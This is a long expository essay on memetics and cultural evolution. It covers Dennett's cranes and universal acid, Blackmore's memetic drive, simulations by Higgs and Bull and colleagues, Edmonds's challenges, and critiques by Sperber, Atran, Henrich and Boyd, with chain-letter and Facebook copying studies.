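Dennett used two kinds of lifting device to explain what follows from seeing natural selection as an algorithm. A skyhook, originally a joke among airmen, hangs from nothing, and Dennett used the word for any supposed source of design that is not the result of mindless processes. A crane stands on the ground, and he used that word for a product of natural selection, or of something natural selection produced, that speeds up further design. *Evolution as Algorithm* (1995), a short conference paper, describes much of the controversy since Darwin as "searchers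 for skyhooks discovering cranes".

One of Dennett's examples is the Baldwin effect, proposed in 1896 by the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who wanted the mind to have some influence on evolution. In this example, animals are born with differently wired brains, and only one wiring produces a very useful trick. If the animals cannot learn, selection cannot favour a nearly correct wiring, because it is no more useful than any other wrong one. If they can change their wiring by trial and error and keep the trick once they find it, those born close to the right wiring are more likely to find it in time. They leave more offspring, and over generations the population is born closer to the trick. Learning therefore lets selection favour nearly correct wirings, even though no animal inherits what its parents learned.

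Dennett also counted sex and genetic engineering as cranes. Genetic engineers use foresight to produce organisms that ordinary evolution never would. On Dennett's view this needs no miracle, because evolution produced the engineers. His claim that design comes from a mindless process is therefore about its ultimate origin, and allows for foresight along the way.

### Universal acid

As schoolboys, Dennett and his friends imagined a universal acid that would eat through any container. He came to think Darwin's idea was like this acid. People tried to keep it inside biology, but a mindless process that could design an eye could presumably design a brain, and then whatever brains produce. Dennett believed most traditional ideas would survive the acid in a changed form.

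Dennett warned against "greedy reductionism", by which he meant explaining everything directly from the lowest level and leaving out the cranes in between. For example, the USS *Constitution*, launched in 1797, seems cramped below decks to visitors because people have grown much taller since. Dennett thought that about ten generations was too short a time for natural selection to have caused this change. People grew taller because of better food, health and living conditions, and they spread those improvements by teaching one another.

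Dennett considered culture the most powerful crane. He adopted Dawkins's idea of memes and argued that they had changed human brains so much that a mind is largely the product of memes. He summed up this view as "A scholar is just a library's way of making another library", though he admitted that he did not find it attractive at first. He also thought Dawkins went too far in saying that people can rebel against their memes, because there is no independent self that could rebel. For example, a priest who values celibacy more than having children is acting on a meme that has become part of who he is.

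Dennett agreed with Dawkins that a meme can spread without being true or useful. A conspiracy theory, for example, can spread when believers take the lack of evidence as proof of how powerful the conspirators are. But Dennett did not conclude that memes are bad for people, because he thought that people mostly pass on what they value, so good ideas tend to spread too. *Panmemetics?* (2019) quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who says that Dennett held in a later book that people had gradually domesticated many of their memes and that culture had become less Darwinian as a result.

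### How much of evolution is adaptation

Gould answered Dennett's book in *Darwinian Fundamentalism* (1997), an essay in the New York Review of Books. He objected to what he saw as an "ultra-Darwinism" that treated practically everything in nature as an adaptation. The quarrel went back to a paper in which Gould and Lewontin criticised biologists for inventing a purpose for every trait. They compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the curved triangles of masonry between the arches and the dome. Mosaics cover the spandrels beautifully, but Gould and Lewontin argued that the spandrels exist only because a dome on round arches leaves gaps.

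Orr repeated the comparison in his review, and Dennett replied that it was ambiguous. "Spandrel" could mean whatever fills the gap, in which case there has to be one, or it could mean this particular shape, which was a good choice among the ways builders could have filled it. The architectural engineer Robert Mark had since shown that the Venetian shape also helps to bear the load of the dome. That weakens the example, but it does not show that every trait has a purpose. Blood is red because of the chemistry of haemoglobin, whether or not redness ever helped anyone. Dennett said that he and everybody else accepted that many features of living things are by-products or accidents. He objected that Gould had given non-biologists the impression that science had discredited explanations by adaptation.

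Orr also asked why Dennett had left out Motoo Kimura, the Japanese geneticist whose neutral theory attributes most molecular evolution to drift. Dennett answered that he was writing about design, and that Kimura's theory concerns changes in genetic sequence that do not affect how an organism works. The answer is fair, but it narrows his thesis. The coin-tossing tournament is a model of drift and has all three features of an algorithm, so calling evolution algorithmic does not show how much of it is adaptation.

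### Heredity in culture

In 1991 Gould wrote that cultural change follows "a different set of principles" from biological evolution. He argued that species stay separate once they have split, whereas human societies constantly borrow from one another. Dennett agreed that societies borrow, and thought this was what made minds so powerful. Separate lines also join in biology, which weakens Gould's objection. Dennett retold Lynn Margulis's account, in which complex cells began when one simple cell invaded another and stayed.

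Inaccurate copying is a more serious problem. Dennett admitted that brains seem designed to alter what they receive. The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued to him that Einstein's theory did not come from millions of random changes to an earlier idea, since each thinker along the way improved it deliberately. Dennett concluded that memes might evolve by natural selection and yet change too fast for anyone to trace their descent. If copying errors exceeded Eigen's threshold, however, selection could not preserve memes at all.

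Dennett's best defence was that people often preserve the meaning when they change the form. *Romeo and Juliet* and *West Side Story* tell the same story in different words, so the copying is much more accurate when judged by story than by sentence. But the more abstract the shared content, the more easily two people could have thought of it separately. If two distant peoples both build boats, that is no evidence of contact. Eyes painted on the bows of both would be more suggestive, and blue hexagons would be very hard to explain without copying.

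Orr called the fitness of memes "strangely tautological", because people call a meme fit only when it is already common. Dennett's book partly supports this criticism. It says that, from the meme's point of view, it is a tautology to say that a meme spread because it was a good replicator. But Dennett also gave testable explanations. For example, he argued that a splendid march by Arthur Sullivan would suit weddings and graduations but is rarely used there because people know it as "Behold, the Lord High Executioner". If audiences forgot the words, he suggested, the tune might come back into use.

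Dennett called the prospects for a rigorous science of memetics doubtful, and Orr took this as a retreat. Dennett replied that nobody doubts that birds' nest-building evolved, even though the evidence of how it evolved is probably gone forever. The case for nest-building is stronger, however, because biologists already know that birds inherit genes, that the genes vary and that they affect behaviour. Critics of memes doubt whether ideas are inherited in the required way at all.

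## Memetics as a research programme, 1997 to 2005

Dennett doubted that memetics could become a rigorous science, but in the late 1990s several people tried to make it one. Many of the early enthusiasts worked outside universities. Richard Brodie, a former Microsoft executive, and Aaron Lynch, an engineer, each published a popular book on memes in 1996. *Betwixt the Popular and Academic* (Jesiek, 2003) argues that memetics, unusually, gained a popular following before it gained much academic standing. The *Journal of Memetics*, which was peer-reviewed and online, began publication in 1997. Two years later the British psychologist Susan Blackmore published *The Meme Machine*, which set out a full theory of memes and their effect on human evolution.

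### What Blackmore counted as a meme

Dawkins had said that memes spread by imitation in a broad sense. Blackmore defined imitation more strictly, and Blackmore (2018), in *Gene and Meme*, still gives the core definition of a meme as "that which is imitated". By this definition, most of what goes on in a person's head is not a meme. Someone who fears dogs after being bitten did not copy the fear from anyone. Contagious yawning is not a meme either, because people already know how to yawn. Blackmore also excluded some learning from others. When blue tits in Britain began opening milk bottles, one bird's pecking may only have drawn another's attention to the bottle, leaving the second bird to work out the technique for itself. She insisted on imitation because it passes on the form of a behaviour, which gives culture the heredity that selection needs.

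How well imitation preserves a meme depends partly on what people copy. Blackmore distinguished copying the product from copying the instructions. A cook who tries to reproduce a soup by tasting it copies the product, including any excess salt, while a cook who follows the recipe copies the instructions and doesn't repeat the previous cook's mistake. In his foreword to Blackmore's *The Meme Machine*, Dawkins imagined a line of children, each copying the previous child's drawing of a Chinese junk, which would soon become unrecognisable. If the children instead taught one another to fold a paper junk, it would have a much better chance of surviving, because each child would learn a series of definite steps and would straighten a crooked fold.

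If folding the junk takes 20 steps and a child learns each one correctly 99% of the time, about 82% of children (0.99^20) will learn the whole sequence. By Eigen's reasoning, the junk will persist if each child who can fold it teaches more than about 1.2 others on average. Without the habit of correcting small slips, the error rate would be higher and each child would have to teach more children.

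Blackmore used the word "memeplex", short for "co-adapted meme complex", for a group of memes that spread better together than separately. A chain letter is a small one, combining an instruction to copy the letter with a promise for those who obey and a threat for those who don't. She treated religions as large memeplexes, and the sense of self as another, since people defend and repeat ideas they regard as their own. But a meme can also travel in a memeplex without helping it, as Brodie pointed out, so finding two ideas together is not evidence that either helps the other to spread.

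### Memetic drive

Blackmore's most original proposal concerned the brain. According to Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, brain volume in the human lineage roughly tripled in two million years, from 400–500 to 1,300–1,500 cubic centimetres. Large brains use a lot of energy and make birth difficult, so something must have favoured them strongly. Blackmore thought it was imitation. *Song and dance*, a study of the evolution of music, divides the early part of her argument into selection for imitation, for imitating the best imitators and for mating with them. The full process, which she called memetic drive, runs as follows:

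1. Some people are genetically better at imitation. They learn useful skills faster than they could by trial and error, and they leave more children.
2. Other people gain by copying the best imitators, whom Blackmore called "meme fountains", because these have the most skills to copy. Genes for choosing good models spread.
3. People also gain by choosing good imitators as mates, because their children are likely to inherit the ability.
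4. Which people count as the best imitators now depends on which memes are popular. If songs are popular, good singers gain status and mates, even if singing does not help anyone to survive. Genes for copying songs spread, and this lets more songs spread.

Blackmore explained language in the same way. A speaker can reach several listeners at once, and they can copy distinct words more accurately than a continuous cry. On her account, sounds with these advantages spread, and people who could copy them did better than those who could not, so the brain became suited to language.

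If Blackmore was right, better imitators among related species should have larger brains, and imitation should use brain regions that expanded greatly in humans. However, much simpler theories predict the same things. The first three steps are ordinary selection for a useful ability, and any theory in which learning from others helped early humans survive would also predict larger brains. Only the fourth step gives memes an independent role, because in it selection favours genes for copying things that became popular without being useful. That step is very hard to test, since the songs of early humans left no trace.

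### Higgs's mimetic transition

Higgs (2000), in *The mimetic transition*, used a simulation to test whether selection for imitation could explain large brains. The simulated individuals learned memes from one another, some of which raised their fitness and some of which lowered it. Genes determined how well each individual could imitate. Better imitation required a larger brain, and the model could include a fitness penalty for brain size.

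Imitation improved slowly at first because there was little worth copying. Then the population reached a threshold at which memes could spread like an epidemic, and imitative ability, the number of memes each individual knew and average fitness all rose sharply. In some cases this happened despite a substantial fitness penalty for larger brains.

The arithmetic of epidemics explains why the change was sudden. If each person who learns a meme passes it to 0.9 others on average, a new meme reaches about ten people before it dies out. At 0.95 it reaches about twenty. Above 1 it can keep spreading until few people are left to learn it. A small improvement in imitation when the average is near 1 therefore greatly increases how much culture there is to learn.

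Higgs's result supports the idea that imitation and brain size can increase together. It doesn't show memes driving genetic evolution away from what is useful, because average fitness rose. Later simulations have found a similar feedback. In Markov and Markov's simulation, individuals began with no capacity to remember learned skills, and parents needed more resources to raise a child with a larger brain. Runaway growth was possible when individuals occasionally invented useful skills that were hard to learn. It was more likely when some skills helped the individual and others helped the group. Natural selection among individuals did not remove harmful traditions from the culture, but competition between groups could.

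### When memes evolve faster than genes

Memes can spread faster than genes, because a person can learn a new song in an afternoon but can pass on a new gene only by having children. In *On Meme-Gene Coevolution*, Bull, Holland and Blackmore (2000) simulated the effects of this difference in speed by adapting the NKCS model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman had designed to study species that evolve together.

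Their version has a string of 64 genes and a string of 64 memes, each either 0 or 1. A gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K other genes and C memes. The computer assigns a random value between 0 and 1 to each of the 2^(K+C+1) possible combinations. Memes work in the same way, and the fitness of each string is the average of its 64 contributions. With K and C both equal to 1, there are eight combinations. A gene might contribute 0.75 while the meme it depends on is 0, but only 0.47 after that meme changes to 1, although the gene has not changed.

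Bull and colleagues' model changes one unit of each string at random and keeps the change if that string's own fitness rises. They varied the number of meme generations per gene generation and averaged a hundred runs for each setting. Each run lasted 5,000 gene generations.

When the strings depended on each other only slightly, the difference in speed hardly mattered. Once this dependence, C, was above about 2, genes began to do worse even when memes evolved at only a thirtieth of their rate. When memes evolved ten times as fast as genes, gene evolution effectively stopped, and the most dependent genes did no better than a random walk. Memes began to benefit at about a tenth of the genes' rate, and the benefit levelled off at about thirty times that rate. The faster string has time to adapt before the slower one changes again, while the slower string's circumstances keep changing.

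In a second experiment, genes could sometimes block changes that helped the memes but harmed the genes. If they blocked most such changes, the genes recovered and the memes almost stopped evolving. When memes evolved quickly, genes gained a sustained benefit only by blocking more than about 70% of the harmful changes. Bull and colleagues suggested that people might need larger brains to choose among memes this well, which would be another memetic explanation of brain size.

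However, the role of brain size in this explanation is an assumption, because the model includes neither brains nor imitation. In the first experiment, where genes cannot block memes, genes and memes also follow identical rules, so swapping their names would make no difference. The result applies to any two closely linked things that evolve at different speeds, such as a virus and its host. Whether it applies to human culture depends on how strongly genes and memes affect each other's success, which the model cannot determine. Bull and colleagues also reported a simulation by Michael Best in which imitation guided genetic evolution towards a useful goal. When culture and genes pushed towards opposite goals, genetic evolution combined with individual learning prevailed over culture.

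### The theory that already existed

By 2000 other researchers had been modelling how genes and culture interact for more than twenty years. Their field, gene-culture coevolution, adapts the mathematics of population genetics to traits that people learn. That year, in the *Journal of Memetics*, Jeremy Kendal and Kevin Laland argued that these models already provided the formal theory that memetics lacked.

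Memeticists often replied that gene-culture theory ultimately treats genes as controlling culture. Feldman and Laland (1996) had already explained in *Gene-culture coevolutionary theory* that the models do not require this. Modellers may assume that people adopt traits because of their genes, or regardless of how the traits affect biological fitness.

Suppose that people with a certain belief raise 10% fewer children than others, and that all their children adopt it. In each generation, everyone without the belief also meets one person at random and, if that person is a believer, adopts the belief with probability f. While the belief is rare, the number of believers multiplies by 0.9 × (1 + f) per generation, so the belief spreads if f is more than 1/9, or about 11%. If f is 20%, the belief eventually reaches everyone, although it reduces the number of children believers raise.

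Dawkins described this effect in his example of celibacy. The calculation requires only a probability that one person will come to believe what another does, not discrete memes or exact copying. It also shows that a harmful trait does not spread merely because people can copy it, since this one dies out below 11%. Blok (2001), in *Can memes drive genes?*, reached a similarly conditional answer about Blackmore's theory. In his model, culture could dominate genetic evolution only if people interacted within small groups or neighbourhoods.

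### The Journal of Memetics

The journal's editors chose the papers for a 1998 symposium on memetics in Namur, Belgium. One speaker argued that memes are interactors as well as replicators, and another proposed criteria for what makes a meme successful. The anthropologist Robert Aunger organised a conference in Cambridge in 1999, where Hull told memeticists to start doing memetics instead of talking about it.

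Much of the debate was about what a meme is. The psychologist Juan Delius thought that memes were patterns of connections between nerve cells, but nobody could check whether two brains contained the same pattern. Others, including the geneticist Derek Gatherer, preferred to study behaviour and artefacts, which researchers could observe and count. However, counting how many people wear a hat does not show whether they copied it from one another. The dispute grew so heated that the Namur symposium passed a motion calling for an end to debates about definitions.

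Chvaja's *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (2020) counts 41 original studies in the journal's eight years. The journal closed in 2005 because it was receiving too few good submissions. This shows that few researchers had found a way to use the theory, though not that the theory was false. Whiten had already made the same complaint in 2001, titling a review *Plenty of profile but a dearth of results*.

### Edmonds's three challenges

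In *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (2002), Bruce Edmonds, a social modeller and one of the journal's editors, challenged memeticists to produce a conclusive case study, a theory of when memetic models are useful, and a simulation in which memes emerge without the programmer putting them there. He predicted that researchers would otherwise increasingly ignore the field.

For the case study, Edmonds wanted a physical copying mechanism rather than one hidden in the mind. The mechanism had to copy accurately through unbroken lines of descent long enough for adaptation to occur. Researchers had to show that successful variants had identifiable advantages, and the numbers had to agree with population genetics, including the Price equation. He recommended modest, well-documented subjects. Lawyers, for example, copy the exact wording of phrases that have succeeded in court, because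 new wording might invite a new interpretation.

Edmonds's other candidate was nursery rhymes. Metre and rhyme help children remember them accurately, and printed versions go back hundreds of years. But the printed versions are also a problem, because Edmonds ruled out cases in which people mostly copy from a few central sources, as parents do when they read rhymes from a popular book.

Edmonds used the number 192 bus, which runs from Stockport to central Manchester, to show why memetics needs a theory of when to use memetic models. One person may tell another about the bus, but people who need to be sure will check the timetable. The information is popular because it is true and helps people to travel, so treating it as a self-interested meme adds nothing. A nursery rhyme may be different, if almost any monotonous verse would send a child to sleep and the ones that survive are the easiest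 to remember. Edmonds wanted a testable theory that could tell such cases apart using information that researchers could obtain. He also doubted that brains evolved for the benefit of memes, since such a demanding organ would not have evolved unless carrying memes generally helped people.

Edmonds required the simulation to contain individuals whose behaviour outsiders would find believable. Imitation had to develop from their interactions, and then an evolutionary process had to emerge that no longer depended directly on the individuals' interests. He compared this to simulating the origin of life from chemicals.

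### What memeticists achieved

None of the main candidates met these challenges in full. Some of the best evidence of memes came from birds. Alejandro Lynch and Allan Baker applied population genetics to elements of birdsong, and attributed differences between populations to new variants building up faster than migrating birds could spread them. Their work on copying was careful and quantitative, but differences can build up in this way without any song being better at spreading than another, so it did not show the adaptation that Edmonds wanted. Gatherer (2002), in *Identifying cases of social contagion using memetic isolation*, compared a simulation of neighbouring societies with ethnographic data to find traits that had spread by contagion. Contagion alone does not meet the challenges, since a trait can spread from person to person without forming long lines of descent in which adaptation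 takes place.

Gene-culture models offered part of a theory of when a trait should count as a self-interested meme. In the example of the harmful belief, the factor 0.9 measures the belief's effect on its holders' families, and 1 + f measures its spread to other people. Edmonds had suggested comparing two quantities of this kind. To meet his challenge, someone would have had to measure them for real traits and test the predictions. The simulations by Higgs and by Bull and colleagues did not meet the remaining challenge, because both began with memes already in place.

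In the title of an article in the journal's last issue, Edmonds wrote that memetics had "failed to produce substantive results". *Memetics is Dead but What’s the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) quotes the article's main points. Edmonds distinguished a broad approach, which uses evolutionary models of culture without needing a close analogy with genes, from a narrow approach that relies on the analogy. He argued that only the narrow approach had failed. He thought that memeticists had often put familiar facts in new words, and had tried to explain religion and consciousness before they had evidence or detailed causal models.

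Chvaja attributes the failure of memetics to its origins. Dawkins had developed his ideas while arguing that selection acts on genes rather than groups. Memeticists inherited the belief that evolution needs discrete units with interests of their own, so they concentrated on defining those units. Gene-culture theorists instead asked how learned traits affected the people who had them, which gave them testable predictions.

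Some memeticists stopped using the word "meme", including Kate Distin, who published *The Selfish Meme* in 2005 but called her next book *Cultural Evolution* and explained in an appendix why she had abandoned memes. Blackmore continued to defend them, and in 2005 she discussed the neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni's work on imitation in a commentary called "Evidence for memetic drive?". *Memetics does provide a useful way* (Blackmore, 2010) returned to the principle that information copied with variation and selection must evolve. Edmonds could have accepted that principle, since he was asking for a case in which it explained something that other theories did not.

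In 2019 Blackmore wondered whether memetics differed from ordinary cultural evolution theory, and wrote, "If they are the same, I might as well give up on memetics!" Her encyclopedia article illustrates the difference with the European witch persecutions, in which courts executed an estimated forty to fifty thousand people. In memetics, beliefs and practices can evolve for their own benefit, so a persecution can spread although it brings great suffering. For example, accused people named accomplices under torture, and the accomplices' trials produced further names. But gene-culture models also allow harmful traits to spread, so the harm is not evidence for one theory over the other. Evidence for memetics in particular would have to show that towns copied specific methods from one another, and that the methods that led to the most new trials became common.

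## The case against memes, and the replies

Edmonds argued that memetics had produced too few results. Several anthropologists and psychologists raised the more basic objection that culture doesn't consist of things people copy, so more research could never have made memetics a science like genetics. Some of their arguments apply only to memes as Dawkins and Blackmore defined them, but others would count against any theory that explains culture by natural selection.

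### Units

Critics often complained that nobody can say where one meme ends and the next begins. Dawkins's test is whether people can copy a part on its own, but this doesn't help with traits that vary by degree. An apprentice arrow maker learns roughly how long an arrow should be, and it would be odd to suppose a separate meme for every length.

In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002), the anthropologists Henrich and Boyd replied that evolutionary theory does not need units. Biologists' models of traits like height, for example, ignore individual genes. The Price equation requires only something measurable. Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson's 1985 book contains 38 models of cultural evolution, half of which treat culture as varying continuously.

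Henrich and Boyd showed how to calculate changes in hunting habits without dividing the habits into memes. Suppose hunters differ in how long they chase prey and in the length of their arrows, and young hunters prefer to learn from the most successful. If the two habits vary independently, the change in average chasing time due to this preference is λρVar(y). Here λ is the number of extra kills from an extra hour of chasing, ρ is how much each extra kill raises a hunter's chance of attracting a learner, and Var(y) is the variance in chasing time. If an extra hour brings 2 kills, each kill raises the chance by 5% and the variance is 1, the average rises by 0.1 hours, or six minutes, per generation.

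The lack of units is therefore a problem for memetics in particular. It also weakens the claim that memes evolve for their own benefit, because an arrow length halfway between two others belongs to no line of copies that could benefit.

### Whether people copy ideas

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that even a perfect resemblance is not evidence of copying. Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, set three conditions for one thing, B, to be a replica of another, A:

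1. A must be a cause of B.
2. B must resemble A in the relevant respects.
3. The process that produces B must get the information that makes B resemble A from A itself.

Contagious laughter meets the first two conditions but not the third. One person's laugh sets off another's, and the two sound alike, but the second person did not learn how to laugh by listening to the first. Blackmore had excluded contagious yawning from memes for the same reason. Sperber thought that much of culture spreads the way laughter does.

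He compared two drawings that people see briefly and then reproduce from memory. People do badly with a meaningless scribble and well with a five-pointed star, because they recognise the star and draw their own. A star could pass through a hundred people unchanged this way, although each of them used the previous drawing only to identify which familiar shape to draw.

Dawkins used the example of children learning to fold a paper junk to answer doubts about fidelity, since each child straightens crooked folds. Sperber thought this correction counted against copying, because the straightness cannot come from a crooked fold. The child must supply it from what they already know about folding paper and about what the teacher intends. He complained that memeticists explained stable culture by shared instructions, when they needed to explain how people come to share those instructions. Sperber was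 right about the straightness, but the order of the folds must come from the teacher, since hardly any child would discover how to make a junk unaided.

A post on the blog Memelogic, *Comments on "An objection to the memetic approach of culture"* (2010), replies that everyone who can draw a star once learned the shape from somebody, so the copying happened earlier. That may be true, but a star drawn by someone who has seen thousands of them has no single "parent", so there is no line of descent along which small changes could accumulate.

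Language is a harder case for both sides. Children hear sentences and work out the rules of grammar for themselves, and Sperber thought inborn dispositions help them do it. Yet children in Tokyo and London learn different rules, so part of the information must come from the people around them.

In *Replicate After Reading*, Maarten Boudry (2018) treats copying as a question of how much information passes and at what level of detail. He distinguishes between what a learner extracts from a model and what the model only evokes from the learner's memory. For example, someone who knows eight simple shapes and sees a star extracts three bits of information, enough to pick one shape out of eight, and memory supplies the rest. An unfamiliar pattern on a grid of 100 black or white squares could require 100 bits.

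Sperber wanted memeticists to show that cultural items "inherit all or nearly all their relevant properties" from the items they replicate. Whether they can depends largely on which properties count as relevant. Tyler's *More Memetic Misunderstandings*, a talk in defence of memetics, gives the example of a joke that the teller ends with a laugh. People who retell it add their own laugh, so they copy the idea of laughing at that point but not the sound. This is a reasonable answer if the memeticist says in advance which properties should persist, but someone who chooses them afterwards can always find something that two items share.

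### Cultural attraction

People change nearly everything they pass on, yet some folk tales last for centuries. Sperber (2011), in *Cultural Attractors*, argued that the changes lean towards a few forms, which he called attractors, because people find those forms easier to remember or more satisfying. Random changes would instead carry each tale further from the original. *Little Red Riding Hood* would be simpler if it ended when the wolf eats the child. Sperber guessed that someone who had heard only that version would either not repeat it (selection) or add a happy ending (attraction).

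The anthropologist Scott Atran similarly argued in *Inference versus imitation in cultural creation* (2001) that accurate transmission of ideas is the exception, and supported this with some small tests. Students expected to agree on what several of the Ten Commandments meant, but their explanations varied widely. Other participants restated proverbs such as "Let a thousand flowers bloom". Those who were autistic tended to stay close to the original words, while the rest drew a wide range of morals that shared little with the proverb. People in these tests interpreted the sentences freely, but the sentences themselves have lasted for a very long time. People can copy a text accurately while reconstructing its meaning, so the fidelity objection may apply to a proverb's meaning but not to its wording.

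Attraction and selection can also pull against each other. Suppose that listeners find the grim ending so striking that they retell that version 1.2 times for every retelling of the happy one. However, 10% of the people who retell it add a happy ending, and nobody makes the opposite change. If p is the grim version's share of all tellings, its share in the next round is:

p′ = (1.2 × 0.9 × p)/(1 + 0.2p)

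While the grim version is rare, its share, p, grows by about 8% a round, since 1.2 × 0.9 is 1.08. Growth stops when 1 + 0.2p reaches 1.08, at a share of 40%. From then on, selection adds about 4.4 percentage points each round and attraction removes the same amount. The grim version survives only if fewer than one in six retellers change the ending. If 30% change it, the grim version dies out, because 1.2 × 0.7 is 0.84, which is less than 1.

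The arithmetic is that of Eigen's error threshold, except that the errors here all lead to the same result, so a stable tale replaces the grim one. Someone who counted versions and found only happy endings might wrongly conclude that listeners prefer to repeat them, when in this example they prefer to repeat the grim ones.

### Adaptation without faithful copying

Sperber and Atran concluded that reconstruction usually overwhelms selection in culture. Henrich and Boyd accepted their premises for the sake of argument and used three mathematical models to show that the conclusion doesn't follow.

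The first model has two attractors. One of Henrich and Boyd's illustrations comes from Illinois, where almost all sharecropping contracts split the crop either equally or two to one in the landowner's favor. Simple ratios are presumably easier to remember. In the model, a number between 0 and 1 represents what a person thinks is fair, with the equal split at 0 and the two-to-one split at 1. Learners who observe someone above 0.6 end up halfway between that person's view and 1, while those who observe someone below 0.6 end up halfway between that person's view and 0. People at 1 are slightly more successful, so they attract 5% more learners than people at 0.

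If views are spread evenly at first, everyone is within 0.02 of an attractor after five rounds, with roughly 40% of people near 1. After that, anyone who learns from a person near 1 also ends up near 1, just as if they were copying a discrete unit. With its 5% advantage, the two-to-one contract then spreads to 99% of the population in about a hundred rounds, although chance can prevent this in a small population. Strong attractors determine which options exist, and weak selection determines which one spreads. But this requires at least two attractors. The *Little Red Riding Hood* example has only one, and selection can at best counteract its pull.

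The second model shows how groups can preserve an idea that individuals copy badly. Suppose that 90% of people believe A and the rest believe B, and that learners misjudge a person's belief 20% of the time. If each learner adopts the apparent belief of one random person, A's share falls to 74%, then to 64%, and heads towards 50%. If each learner instead observes ten people and adopts whichever belief seems more common, tossing a coin to break ties, A's share rises to about 94%. When everyone believes A, only about 2% of these learners adopt B, compared with 20% of learners who observe one person.

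This tendency to conform protects common beliefs, whether or not they are good. Henrich and Boyd showed that a belief can still spread if its holders are twice as successful and so attract twice as many learners. But with the same ten observations and a 20% error rate, a rare belief with only a 20% advantage would stay at about 3% of the population. Selection therefore needs to be much stronger than it would with accurate copying.

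In the third model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical attempt falls short by an amount α, but attempts vary, and β measures how much. A few learners do better than the expert, through luck or a useful mistake. With N learners, the average level of skill changes in each generation by:

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If α is 5 and β is 1, a group of 50 loses about half a unit of skill per generation, while a group of 200 gains about 0.9. Skill holds steady at about 83 learners. Greater variation between attempts helps because it gives the next generation a better top attempt to copy. Henrich used this approach elsewhere to argue that a sudden fall in population caused Tasmanians to lose complex technology over the last 8,000 years.

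These models show that inaccurate copying does not rule out adaptation. They cannot show how accurately people learn or how strong real attractors are, which Henrich and Boyd regarded as empirical questions. This defence does little to help memetics, because skill accumulates in the third model without any replicas. No two people in that model ever have exactly the same skill.

### Copying in chain letters and on Facebook

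Copying is easiest to measure in written text. In *Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories* (2003), Charles Bennett, Ming Li and Bin Ma studied 33 versions of a chain letter that people had photocopied, retyped and posted to one another. They wanted to reconstruct its family tree without deciding in advance which differences mattered, so they used a file-compression program, which saves space by storing repeated text only once. Two letters that share most of their text take up little more space compressed together than one does alone. They used this to calculate a distance between every pair of letters, then used a standard method from biology to build the tree from those distances.

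Letters with the same peculiar changes mostly fell on the same branches of the tree, as expected if the changes had passed from copy to copy. This is good evidence of descent, but it does not show that any branch grew because its wording made people more likely to copy it.

Adamic, Lento and colleagues had far more data for *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014). They followed 4,087 texts that spread on Facebook in more than 460 million posts between April 2009 and October 2011. Facebook did not yet have a share button, so people usually copied and pasted a friend's post and could change it before posting. To find the likely source of each new version, the researchers looked for the most similar earlier post by one of the user's friends.

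One of these texts began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers to post it for the rest of the day. About 89% of its copies were exact, and one version appeared more than 470,000 times. Some people changed "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours", and later copies on the same branch kept the change. Text on Facebook therefore had the heredity that critics of memes doubted, although Adamic and colleagues had selected posts that asked people to copy them.

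Only a few texts changed in more than half of their copies, and these were mostly games that asked users to add something about themselves. In one game, users added their place of birth, and many produced identical posts because they came from the same large city, not because they had copied its name from one another. This is a real example of the problem Sperber described, in which items look like copies but are similar for another reason.

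### Popularity and fitness

Orr complained that "fit memes spread" is circular. Memeticists sometimes made the existence of memes a matter of definition too. Blackmore, for example, claimed that memes exist "by definition" if people imitate each other and pass on information of some kind. In *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, Gil-White objected that this stretches "replication" to cover any passing on of information, and then relies on the word's strict meaning to conclude that Darwin's theory applies.

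Biologists can face the same circularity, but they avoid it by measuring fitness separately. With Spiegelman's RNA, for example, they can time how fast each kind doubles on its own and then predict what will happen in a mixture.

The Facebook study shows why popularity is poor evidence of fitness. Adamic and colleagues compared their data with the Yule process, a model in which every post is equally likely to be copied next and every copy is equally likely to contain a change. If changes are very rare, the chance that a version has exactly y copies is 1/(y(y + 1)), so half of all versions have one copy and one in a hundred has at least 100, although none is better than the others. Versions that appear early have more time to be copied, and each new copy can itself be copied.

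The model also predicts how unevenly copies should be distributed among the versions of a text. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality, is 0 when all versions are equally common and approaches 1 when one version has nearly all the copies. For a small mutation rate μ, the model gives a coefficient of (1 − μ)/(1 + μ), or about 0.80 for the health-care post's rate of 0.11. Among 876 texts that spread mainly between friends, the mutation rate and the Gini coefficient had a correlation of −0.97. Adamic and colleagues concluded that most changes made no difference to how often people copied a text.

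Some wording did seem to help texts spread. Versions containing "paste if you agree" had on average 2.84 times as many copies as versions of the same text without it, and those containing "see how many people" had 2.85 times as many. Some versions predicted that most readers wouldn't copy them but an admirable few would. These averaged about 11 copies, compared with 7 overall. People transferred this formula from one text to another, much as bacteria exchange genes.

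Each of the two phrases occurs in more than twenty texts, so someone could estimate its effect from half of those texts and test the estimate on the rest. This would measure fitness without depending on the success that fitness was supposed to explain. It still wouldn't show whether the phrase caused the extra copies, since the people who added it may have had more friends.

### Choice, direction and power

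People also changed the health-care post to suit their friends. On a scale from −2 for very liberal to +2 for very conservative, those who posted versions about health care averaged −0.87. A version complaining that Obamacare rations care spread among people who averaged +0.96, and a joke about being unable to afford beer spread among people near the middle. These changes were presumably deliberate, and Adamic and colleagues treated such deliberate changes as a critical difference from biology.

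Pinker thought that calling useful cultural changes "Lamarckian" explained nothing, because the creativity lies in whatever produces them. Tyler replies that we can often see what produces them. For example, bakers who notice that people prefer smaller cakes can change the recipe to use smaller tins. Inheritance still matters, because the details of a tradition often depend on old accidents. Several teams designing a keyboard from scratch would each produce a different layout, but most people still use QWERTY.

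Boyd and Richerson included purposeful improvement in their models and called it guided variation. For example, suppose all the farmers in a district sow ten days too early. Each farmer learns the date from a parent and then corrects a fifth of the error through experience. The error falls to 8 days in the first generation, 6.4 in the second and about 5 in the third. Selection contributes nothing, because everyone in a generation sows on the same day, so all the improvement is in the transmission term of the Price equation.

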